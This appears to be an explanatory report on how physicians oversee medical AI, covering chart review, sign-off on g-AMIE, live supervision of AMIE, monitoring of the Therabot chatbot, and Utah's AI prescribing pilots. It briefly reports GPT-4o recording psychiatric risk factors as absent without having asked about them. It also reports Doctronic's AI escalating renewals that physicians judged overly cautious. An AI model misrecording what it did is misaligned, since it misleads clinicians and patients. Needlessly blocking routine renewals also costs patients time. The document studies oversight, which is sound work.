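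In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues applied a tool of this kind to 795 randomly selected records from three US hospitals. They compared it with the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and with the Patient Safety Indicators, which search discharge codes automatically. At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed everything available on the same patients, so the researchers could estimate each method's sensitivity.

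| Method | Adverse events found at three hospitals | Share of affected patients found at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Together the three methods found 393 events, and a third of the patients had at least one. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, but their staff had reported almost none of these events.

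The trigger tool found four of the eight events that contributed to a death, and the discharge codes found the other four. The 94.9 percent is only an estimate, because the separate team also relied on records and could have missed the same undocumented events. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute.

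Later studies support the main finding. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers found adverse drug events at 37 times the rate of voluntary reports. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reporting found about 4 percent as many events as trigger-based review. It also cites a review in which trigger-tool reviewers had an average kappa of 0.65. That is about twice Goldman's average for quality of care, perhaps because it is easier to agree that a patient was harmed than that a doctor was at fault.

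*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies. Of the 75 that used the Global Trigger Tool, ten reported how accurate it was. Its average sensitivity was 86.6 percent, and 54.5 percent of the records with a trigger contained an adverse event. Physicians therefore spent some time on false alarms, but far less than they would have spent reading every chart in full.

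Hospitals don't need large samples for this, because harm is common among their patients. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) used 20 random records a month from a Swedish hospital. At the rate Classen and colleagues found, about seven of those 20 patients would have had an adverse event. A good AI renewal service should harm a far smaller share of its patients, so 20 records a month would show very little.

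The method also depends on the entries that nurses, laboratories and pharmacists add to a hospital chart over several days, some of which reveal harm that the treating doctor never mentioned. An AI's transcript usually ends with the conversation, so a company that wanted to use triggers would need later information about its patients, such as new laboratory results, emergency visits or another doctor stopping the drug.

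For lisinopril renewals, one trigger could be a high potassium result within a month. The tool would then flag the man who took ibuprofen for review, even though ibuprofen does not appear in his transcript. He might already have been harmed by then, but the company could add a question about painkillers for later patients.

### Supervision as it happens

A supervisor who is present can prevent an error that a chart reviewer could only find afterward. Teaching hospitals rely on this idea when they have senior physicians, called attendings, oversee doctors in training.

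*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) tested closer supervision at a large US teaching hospital. For part of the nine-month trial, each of 22 attendings joined the trainees' morning rounds on patients already in the hospital. For the other part, the attending was available but did not join them. The order of the two parts was random. The analysis covered 1,259 patients.

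Medical errors occurred at a rate of 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision, a 15 percent difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). Judging by the published intervals, the true effect could be anything from about a 35 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase. The trial didn't show that closer supervision prevents errors, but a useful benefit remains possible.

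All 20 attendings who answered the survey rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they didn't. Interns, the most junior doctors, spoke less when an attending was present (55 minutes on average, compared with 64) and felt less efficient and less autonomous.

Ciarkowski, a physician at the University of Utah, notes that the trial took place at a single hospital whose training programme emphasises autonomy. Even under standard supervision, trainees could consult an attending when they needed help, so the trial measured the benefit of adding supervision to a system that already had some. Supervision might help more where there was none. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) states that earlier research had found that clinical supervision improved patient safety, but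 that its effect on other aspects of quality was unknown.

In psychotherapy, "bug-in-the-eye" supervision is closer to live supervision of a chatbot. A supervisor watches the session as it happens and types advice on a screen that only the therapist can see. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that found live supervision better than no supervision, but no better than other forms, such as discussing a recording afterwards.

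Schreyer and colleagues also pooled trials of all kinds of supervision. Patients' symptoms improved by an extra 0.24 standard deviations with the supervision being tested, a small effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (95% interval 0.00 to 0.48). Therapists who received it became clearly more competent than those who had no supervision, but not clearly more competent than those who had another kind. Only three of the 32 studies in the review had a low risk of bias.

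These results may not transfer well to AI, because a clinician's supervisor is partly there to teach. A therapist who discusses a mistake after one session can do better in the next, so delayed feedback may work as well as live feedback. But a supervisor watching an AI talk to a suicidal patient has to notice the problem and intervene during that conversation.

### Chart review quotas

Some US states require physicians to review a fixed share of charts from nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who diagnose and prescribe but have less training than physicians. Missouri has required physicians to review 10 percent of nurse practitioners' charts every two weeks, and 20 percent of those involving controlled drugs. Tennessee has required them to review 20 percent every month. These quotas are probably the closest legal precedent for reviewing a sample of an AI's prescription renewals.

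There is little direct evidence that chart-review quotas make patients safer. To test a quota, a trial would have to compare similar clinicians with and without it, or with different percentages. In the best-known trial in this area, published in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians with the same authority. The two groups had similar health after six months. This suggests that nurse practitioners can provide good primary care, but the trial did not test whether reviewing their charts helps.

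In theory, a quota catches few errors directly. Physicians who read a random 10 percent of charts with a sensitivity of 0.3 would catch 3 percent of all errors. The clinician under review also writes those charts, with the kinds of omissions that Weiner and colleagues found. A quota could still help in other ways, for example if clinicians are more careful because they know a colleague may read their notes, or if clinician and reviewer start discussing difficult patients. An AI wouldn't benefit from either unless its developer used the reviews to change it.

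### How far the evidence applies to AI

Disagreement between reviewers and outcome bias should affect AI review just as much as chart review, because both problems come from the reviewer. In the pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, clinicians judging AI decisions agreed with each other about as poorly as the physicians in Goldman's meta-analysis did.

When an AI chats with a patient by text, the record can be much better than a human clinician's chart. The transcript is complete, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess whether the AI gave advice about smoking. A reviewer who reads only a summary loses this advantage, because AI-written notes also contain omissions and invented details.

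AI is also easier to test with standardised patients. Peabody's team sent actors to real clinics for 160 visits, whereas a company can run thousands of simulated conversations with its AI before releasing it. The simulated patients could include people who hint that they can't afford a drug, or who forget to mention ibuprofen. But the simulations will contain only problems that somebody thought to include, so the company still needs to review real conversations.

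Reviewers can also learn more from a single AI error than from a single doctor's error. A tired doctor may forget to ask one patient about pregnancy and remember with the next, whereas an AI will probably repeat the omission. The company can find every transcript where the question is missing, contact the affected patients and correct the system. But the AI may repeat the error thousands of times before someone notices, more often than one doctor could.

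Supervisors of human clinicians know their colleagues' training and habits, which no transcript provides. They know that a trainee has passed examinations, and they may know that the trainee asks for help early or tends to rush. They can also make reasonable guesses about what the chart leaves out. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, a supervisor could have trusted most notes of a normal abdomen in a patient with stomach pain, while doubting that anyone had looked in the patient's ears.

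Reviewers can't assume that an AI's false entries will be equally harmless. In the Johns Hopkins pilot, GPT-4o didn't ask psychiatric patients about certain risk factors but recorded that they didn't have them. A psychiatrist would have wanted to ask. A physician who has read hundreds of an AI's transcripts may also learn its habits, but that knowledge can become outdated as soon as the company changes the model.

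## Trials of physician sign-off and live supervision of AI consultations

Supervisors of human clinicians or of an AI can sometimes step in before a mistake reaches the patient. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, people supervised an AI at different points. In one, physicians approved an AI's advice before simulated patients received it. In another, a physician watched every chat between an AI and a real patient. In the third, a trial of a therapy chatbot, staff read the chatbot's messages soon after it sent them.

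### An interview that ends before the advice

g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed") is the version of AMIE that leaves medical advice to a physician. That rules out suggesting a diagnosis, a test, a drug or a change of habits. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* sets out the steps.

The AI starts with a general medical history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections, and explains that a physician will see the transcript. A separate AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts.

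After the chat, another agent writes the note and the draft message. The overseeing physician sees both beside the transcript, edits them, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The ten physicians who helped design this screen all wanted easy access to the transcript, so that they could follow the AI's reasoning and check which symptoms the patient had reported or denied.

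The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 simulated cases. Only half involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle on their own under UK guidance. Actors played each case by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 40 clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, without knowing whether a person or the AI had taken the history. Another 19 physicians graded the results.

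g-AMIE asked about 64 percent of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two groups of clinicians. Good doctors don't ask about every item on such a list, so the other 36 percent were not all mistakes. But the overseer had to work out which of the missing questions mattered, and omissions are hard to notice.

Sign-off also depends on the AI withholding its advice. Graders found no definite advice in g-AMIE's chats, but found some in 15 percent of the early-career physicians' chats and 5 percent of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. However, it can be unclear what counts as advice. In one chat, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help, "but for now, that's fine". A patient could easily take this as reassurance about the blood pressure itself, before any physician had seen the case.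 When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80 percent of the time on whether a turn contained individual advice.

### What the overseers changed

The overseers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, with or without edits, and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four cases.

| Who took the history | Leading diagnosis correct | Message approved | Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | Combined work rated favourably |
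|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 68.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 80% | 20% | 35% |

The "combined work" is the note and message after the overseer's edits, plus the overseer's decision. Graders preferred the cases that began with g-AMIE, mostly because its work was already better before any overseer saw it.

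Across all three groups, the overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the sections, most often the plan. They commonly added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians', for example by deleting the AI's arguments for each diagnosis.

These edits did little to improve the diagnoses. In g-AMIE's cases, they improved the list of diagnoses four times and made it worse 13 times. They also generally made the choice of tests worse, but they improved the arrangements for follow-up.

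The graders thought the overseer's final decision was appropriate in only 30 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. In 26, they thought the overseer had not edited the patient's message appropriately, and in the other four they thought there was too little information. The overseers approved 56 messages, so at least 26 of their approvals were decisions the graders did not endorse. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between physicians, which chart reviewers know well.

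The poor effect of the edits may be partly a statistical artefact called regression towards the mean, a possibility the researchers raised. Most changes to a very good list of diagnoses can only make it worse, whereas a weak list has room to improve. The overseers may also have been editing for purposes the graders didn't reward, such as making a note shorter or more suitable for billing.

Average quality is also a poor measure of whether sign-off prevents rare, dangerous errors. If an AI made a dangerous recommendation in one case out of 500, stopping it would justify a good deal of clumsy editing elsewhere, but a study of 60 cases would probably not include it. So the results don't show that sign-off is useless. They do suggest that physicians don't reliably improve an AI's diagnosis by changing it, at least when they have only the record and the AI is already good.

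The overseers seem to have done better with invented or distorted facts. g-AMIE's notes contained these about as often as the clinicians' notes contained errors of memory. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that gallbladder inflammation was less likely. The researchers concluded from a qualitative review that overseers consistently corrected errors of fact. If so, they did far better than the physicians who edited AI replies to patients and missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Having the transcript beside the note may have helped. But the researchers did not plant known errors, so the study doesn't measure what share of errors the overseers caught.

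### The work of signing off

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation, but that figure is approximate because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer.

The researchers later interviewed seven of the overseers and asked them to rate the effort of reading the transcript, editing the note and message, and deciding what to do next. They rated editing as the most demanding. The overseers felt they had to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. They also wanted the AI to break its long account of the symptoms into bullet points.

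The published findings don't compare reading the transcript with reading the note. The physicians who helped design the screen wanted the transcript, but the study doesn't show how closely the overseers read it or whether it changed their decisions. A company deciding whether to pay physicians to read both could hide the transcript in half of the cases and compare how many planted errors the overseers catch with and without it.

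Overseers also disliked having to choose between approving a message and arranging a follow-up consultation. They wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a blood test or call an ambulance. Without these options, they may have approved some messages that they would otherwise have checked with the patient first. The researchers accept that a better interface might have led to different decisions. Some overseers said they would always want to verify certain warning signs themselves, which they could not do by editing.

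The researchers acknowledge other limits. The patients were actors, the cases were not representative of a real clinic, and nobody had trained the overseers for the task. The clinicians in the comparison groups were not used to withholding advice, and Stutz and Harris warn that the study probably greatly underestimates these clinicians' abilities. The overseers also did not have a full waiting room, and a physician with 40 more cases to approve might edit less and catch fewer errors.

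### A physician watching every chat

Google next tried AMIE with real patients under live supervision. In the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could give patients a list of possible diagnoses, so an error could reach them before they saw a doctor.

Each patient joined a video call from a laptop or desktop computer and shared their screen. A physician watched the chat with their own camera and microphone off. Seven physicians took turns as supervisor. They had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

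- Someone was in immediate danger of harm, whether the patient or another person.
- The AI was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

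The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times. In one case, a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. In another, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 patients, so the limit for each model is about 6 percent. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because the study excluded anyone who was known to be pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Even so, one pregnancy-related problem and one mental health problem came up during chats, because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason in the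 chart. A clinic that relies on screening to keep difficult cases away from an AI should expect some to get through.

People may also behave differently when a doctor is watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that patients who knew about the supervisor were less likely to challenge the AI, for example with claims they had read online. An unsupervised chatbot would face more such challenges.

### What the supervisors could not have caught

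Three physicians graded each conversation afterwards and found weaknesses that had not led any supervisor to stop a chat. By their median rating, AMIE took an inadequate past medical history in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. These gaps were few and may not have mattered, but a live supervisor could have fixed this kind of omission with one question.

The graders also judged AMIE's and the doctors' plans for tests and treatment, without knowing which came from the AI. They rated two of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably for safety and none of the doctors' plans, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had kept AMIE's plans from both the patients and their doctors, so the supervisors could not object to them. The fact that the supervisors stopped no consultations is therefore not evidence of how safe it would be to let AMIE recommend treatment.

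The most informative check was the chart review eight weeks later, which found that AMIE's list had left out the final diagnosis in ten of 98 cases. A supervisor watching the chat might have suspected a gap in some of those lists, but could not have known the diagnoses that depended on a scan, a laboratory test or a specialist.

The patient's own doctor was supposed to read the transcript and summary before the visit as another check. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they reported not having had a chance to read either one. This was partly because research staff had to send the transcripts by email. But a company that counts doctors' reading of the transcript as a safeguard should measure how often they read it.

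### What live supervision costs in time

A supervisor had to help the patient log in, watch the whole chat and hold the conversation afterwards, so supervision took longer than the chat. Older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. Some patients needed help with microphone permissions and screen sharing before they could start. Of the 114 people who began, seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study protocol, and five because the system failed.

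Five of the supervisors gave interviews. They thought AMIE was thorough, compared it to a doctor in training, and described their own role as mostly observing. Their accounts are reassuring about AMIE but less so about supervision as a permanent job, because the seven supervisors watched an average of only 14 chats each (100 completed chats over about seven months). Based on vigilance research, lapses would be expected when someone watches uneventful chats all day, which is far from what these supervisors did. The researchers also didn't test the supervisors' attention, so they couldn't have distinguished a supervisor who missed a problem from one who had nothing to report.

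### Reading a therapy chatbot's messages soon afterwards

Therabot is a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, March 2025) describes a trial that assigned 210 adults to either Therabot or a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms improved significantly among the 106 people who used the app.

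Staff read the chatbot's messages soon after it sent them, rather than approving them in advance, and contacted the participant if something was wrong. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times over inappropriate replies, such as medical advice (Awesome Capital, *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human*, 2025). That is about one intervention for every four people who used the app, although some people may account for several.

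The Boston supervisors, by contrast, stopped none of their 100 chats, but this does not necessarily mean that Therabot was more dangerous. Therabot's users had mental health conditions and could return to the app at any time, whereas the Boston study screened out mental health complaints and gave each patient one chat. The Therabot staff also counted every contact, while the Boston figure covers only chats that a supervisor ended. Counting remarks to patients would have brought the Boston total to three.

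The 15 safety contacts in the Therabot trial were mostly about the participant's condition and would still happen with a good chatbot. The 13 inappropriate replies were the AI's own mistakes, and participants could have read them before anyone followed up. A quick follow-up limits the harm from bad advice if the person hasn't acted on it yet, but it works less well when a reply makes someone feel judged at a bad moment.

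All participants who used Therabot had this monitoring, so the trial measured the chatbot and its monitors together. A company that copied the chatbot without the monitors couldn't assume the same results. Heinz warned that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

The French health company Alan uses a stricter version of the same idea for its medical chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. At the end, the practitioner reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Alan excludes high-risk conversations from the service. Brodeur and colleagues cite Mo as another system in which clinicians seldom needed to intervene.

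Telephone agents are harder to supervise this closely. The US company Hippocratic AI built one called Polaris for low-risk calls, such as checking whether patients are taking their medicines or how they are doing after leaving hospital. A separate AI model monitors each call for safety concerns, and the agent can hand the call to a nurse. A human supervisor would have to follow the call at the speed of speech, with no text to reread and little time to look anything up, so watching two calls at once is harder than watching two typed chats.

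### Comparing review before, during and after

The best time for human review depends on whether the harm comes from a decision, such as a prescription or a treatment plan, or from the conversation itself.

| | Live supervision | Sign-off before release | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it can prevent | Harm from decisions, and some harm from the conversation | Harm from decisions | Harm that a later call can still limit, and repeats of the same error |
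| Information available | The chat so far, and the patient's answers to new questions | The whole record, and any charts or results the physician looks up | The same, and what happened to the patient |
| Attention needed | Continuous, at the patient's pace | A judgement on every case, at a time the physician chooses | A judgement on each case read |
| Physician time per patient, in the example below | At least 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 36 seconds, averaged over everyone |
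| Ability to scale | Poor | Moderate | Good |

The times are based on a 20-minute chat, a review that takes 60 percent as long, and retrospective review of a random 5 percent of cases. At $120 an hour for a physician, live supervision would cost at least $40 a patient, sign-off $24 and retrospective review $1.20. For 10,000 patients a month, a company would need about 22 full-time physicians to watch the chats or 13 to sign them off. One physician could read the 5 percent sample in less than full-time hours.

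Protection differs just as much. With a reviewer sensitivity of 0.3, sign-off on every case would stop about 30 percent of the errors in decisions. Retrospective review of a 5 percent sample would stop less than 1 percent, even if half the errors reviewers noticed could still be reversed.

If live supervisors also notice 30 percent of errors, they stop no more bad decisions than physicians who sign off afterwards, and they take at least two-thirds more time. Live supervision is therefore worth the extra time as a check on decisions only if supervisors notice more errors or can do something useful that a later reader can't. None of the three studies measured how many errors live supervisors notice.

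Sign-off causes delays, which the table doesn't show. If a patient tells the AI about chest pain at 11 at night and the physician opens the case at eight the next morning, the physician may judge the case perfectly but nine hours too late. A service that relies on sign-off needs a way to find urgent cases during the chat, either a person watching or software that can detect them.

A study can also combine the three timings, as the one in Boston did. A supervisor watched each chat, the patient's doctor was supposed to read the transcript before the visit, and researchers checked the diagnosis eight weeks later. The supervisor could question the patient, the doctor could examine them, and the researchers could see how the case turned out.

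### The best case for live supervision

In the invented case of the man who takes lisinopril and ibuprofen, a live supervisor could ask him about painkillers. An overseer in the g-AMIE study would have had to request a follow-up consultation, and a busy physician might approve the renewal to avoid that.

Live supervision also suits the first few hundred uses of a new system, when nobody knows how it will fail. Supervising every consultation is practical at that scale, and a supervisor can notice things no one thought to look for, such as a patient misunderstanding a question. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes live oversight as one approach to maximising patient safety, alongside the sign-off design that Google had already tested in simulation.

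The case for live supervision is strongest in conversations where the words themselves can do harm. If a chatbot responds badly to someone who is thinking about suicide, approving a summary an hour later is no substitute for intervening during the conversation. However, a supervisor on a shared screen reads each reply at the same time as the patient. They can correct a harmful sentence within seconds, but they can't stop the patient from seeing it unless the software holds every reply for approval.

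Watching live also makes some errors harder to judge, because the supervisor sees only the chat so far. If the AI seems to have missed a question, it may still ask it, so a sensible supervisor waits and may then forget to check. Someone reading the finished transcript can see that the AI never asked. They can also reread a confusing answer, check a dose or open the patient's chart without missing the next message.

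A supervisor also sees only what the patient types, so they would not see the man's high potassium result unless they could open his laboratory records.

A live supervisor has to stay alert through long uneventful periods, which gets harder as the AI's errors become rarer. One supervisor could follow several typed chats at once, since patients take time to write, and this would cut costs and perhaps boredom. But two patients might need help at the same moment, and the supervisor would read each chat less closely.

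Another option is to involve people only in questions the AI refers to them. In India, a WhatsApp chatbot called ASHABot answers questions from community health workers and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This takes very little of the nurse-midwives' time, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that the chatbot gives confidently.

### Testing one timing against another

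None of the three studies randomised patients to different timings of oversight. The g-AMIE study compared different history-takers under the same sign-off, the Boston study had no comparison group, and the Therabot trial compared a monitored chatbot with a waiting list. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say that larger studies with controlled comparisons will follow, but don't say whether these will compare forms of oversight.

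A trial with real patients would have to be large. If serious harm occurred in 1 percent of cases under sign-off and 0.5 percent under live supervision, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most companies will not pay for 4,700 supervised chats. A good AI might also harm far fewer than 1 percent of patients, in which case the trial would need even more of them.

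Using actors as patients and planting errors would make the question much cheaper to study. The researchers could have the AI make deliberate mistakes, such as failing to ask about pregnancy, and have clinicians watch the chat, approve the result or read the transcript the next day. They would need roughly 90 planted errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 30 percent from one of 50 percent, and more if each clinician reviewed many of them.

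The planted errors would have to be rare, or the trial would overstate how well live supervisors perform on a normal shift. At one error in 50 chats, 90 errors would take 4,500 chats, or about 1,500 hours of watching at 20 minutes each. The researchers could shorten this by using recorded conversations, but then the supervisors couldn't question the patient, which is the main advantage of supervising live.

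## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah lets two companies' AI systems issue prescriptions to patients, provided that physicians check the AI's work on a set schedule. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions for acne, so it also has to diagnose the patient.

### The review schedules

In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first and later read only a sample. The table is based on the Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic and Bruce's report on Nolla.

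| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | First acne prescriptions, from a short list of topical treatments |
| A physician approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

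For Doctronic's first 1,250 patients, physicians must assess the AI's medication history, its check for drug interactions and its questions about symptoms, as well as its final decision. In the last phase, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review clinical outcomes once a year.

The agreement lists measures such as the AI's approval rate and the physicians' rate of agreement, but it sets no figure that the AI must reach before physicians reduce their role. Regulators wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two begins, so reaching 250 patients should not be enough by itself.

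Press accounts describe a different schedule from the one in the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and then a random 10 percent. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also gave 250 per class, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10 percent of cases in phase two. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, described the schedule that is in the agreement, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

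Whether the quota of 250 applies to each drug category or to all patients combined matters most for the riskier drugs. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine categories, so with a quota per category, physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals before release, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs. With a quota of 250 patients in total, if 4 percent of patients take a blood thinner, physicians might see only ten of them. The signed agreement is the best guide to what Doctronic promised, but the head of the state's AI office can amend the schedule in writing, so the press accounts could reflect a later plan.

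Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its January 2026 launch. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year.

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026 with a physician approving every prescription. It runs for 12 months from the day the service opened, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company, Magic Health. Nolla's quotas are smaller than Doctronic's, and even if 100 patients had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3 percent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which usually do less damage than a badly managed blood thinner.

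### The first five months of renewals

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. It passed the other 28 percent to a physician for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the request. Based on the information the AI had gathered, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all the cases where the AI had recommended it.

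TechTarget, Fierce Healthcare and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) report these results as percentages, without the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in a phase meant for 250 patients, so the total was probably in the hundreds at most. The uncertainty in the results depends on the number of cases. A result of 97 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 91 percent, and 29 out of 30 with one as low as about 83 percent.

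The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but Doctronic can move to cheaper, automated renewals only if the results look good. The state has since started an independent review.

### Why the 97 percent figure could only go up

Suppose the AI recommended 100 renewals. The first physician accepted 91 and asked for more information about the other nine. A second physician read those nine and would have renewed six without more information, which raised the number accepted from 91 to 97.

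Nobody read the 91 accepted renewals a second time. If the AI never asked about painkillers and the first physician didn't notice, the case still counted as an agreement. The second physician could only change disagreements into agreements.

A second physician might well have objected to some of the 91. If this physician had been exactly as demanding as the first, they would have asked for more information in nine of the 100 cases. Both physicians objected in three of those nine, so the other six must be among the 91. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 renewals.

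| How the state could count agreement | Result per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| The first physician approves | 91 |
| At least one of two physicians approves | 97 |
| Both physicians approve | 85, if the second is as demanding as the first |

The last row is hypothetical, and the real second physician may have been more lenient. That much disagreement would be normal for doctors reviewing charts. But a regulator who saw only the 97 percent figure might not know that another way of counting could give 85 percent.

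The State of Utah's slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. To check this, the state would need two physicians to read the same cases, including cases the first had approved. In the five-month results, a second physician read only the cases the first had objected to, and agreed with the first only about a third of the time. Those readings therefore can't show how often physicians agree across all cases.

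The phrase "based on the information the AI had gathered" also limits what agreement can mean. The hypothetical patient renewing lisinopril is taking ibuprofen and has a high potassium result he doesn't know about. Two careful physicians could both correctly judge the renewal appropriate based on the AI's record, even though it would be inappropriate for him.

Doctronic also rated the risk in each case where its AI and the physicians disagreed. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements, but they don't cover errors that the physician missed. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. That is weak evidence of safety, since hospitals that relied on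 voluntary reports missed almost all the harm that chart reviewers later found.

The independent evaluators could fix much of this by rereading a random sample of the renewals the first physician accepted. They would need to read them without knowing what the AI or the physician had decided, and preferably with the patients' lab results.

### When the AI was too cautious

When the AI declined to recommend renewal, Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment with a human clinician. Physicians agreed with 69 percent of these escalations and called the other 31 percent overly cautious. Every 100 requests produced about 19 sensible escalations and nine unnecessary ones.

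Utah said it welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it. An unnecessary appointment takes some of a patient's time, while a wrong renewal can injure them. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

If the company removed only the nine unnecessary escalations, the AI's approval rate would rise from 72 to 81 percent with no loss of safety. But a more lenient AI would probably also approve some of the 19 cases that needed a physician. The company still has a reason to make the AI more lenient, because the AI's approval rate is one of the benchmarks in the agreement. After such a change, data from the first five months would be weaker evidence of how the AI behaves near the new threshold.

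### The earlier study of 500 urgent care visits

Doctronic's application to the state relied on a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care telehealth visits. Two of the study's eight authors were Doctronic's co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Oskowitz. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and also impressed the state.

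The researchers used an AI model to help judge whether the answers matched. A model used this way can miss the same errors as the AI it is checking. Experts then reviewed the roughly 95 cases where the diagnoses differed and rated the AI's performance as better in 36.1 percent of them. That is roughly 34 cases, or 7 percent of all the visits.

As in the Utah results, the extra review covered only disagreements. The AI and the clinician gave the same diagnosis in about 405 visits, and the study counted these as matches even if both were wrong. The experts could therefore find cases where the AI did better than the clinician, but not cases where both made the same mistake. They might also have judged the AI's diagnosis differently if they recognized it by its writing style.

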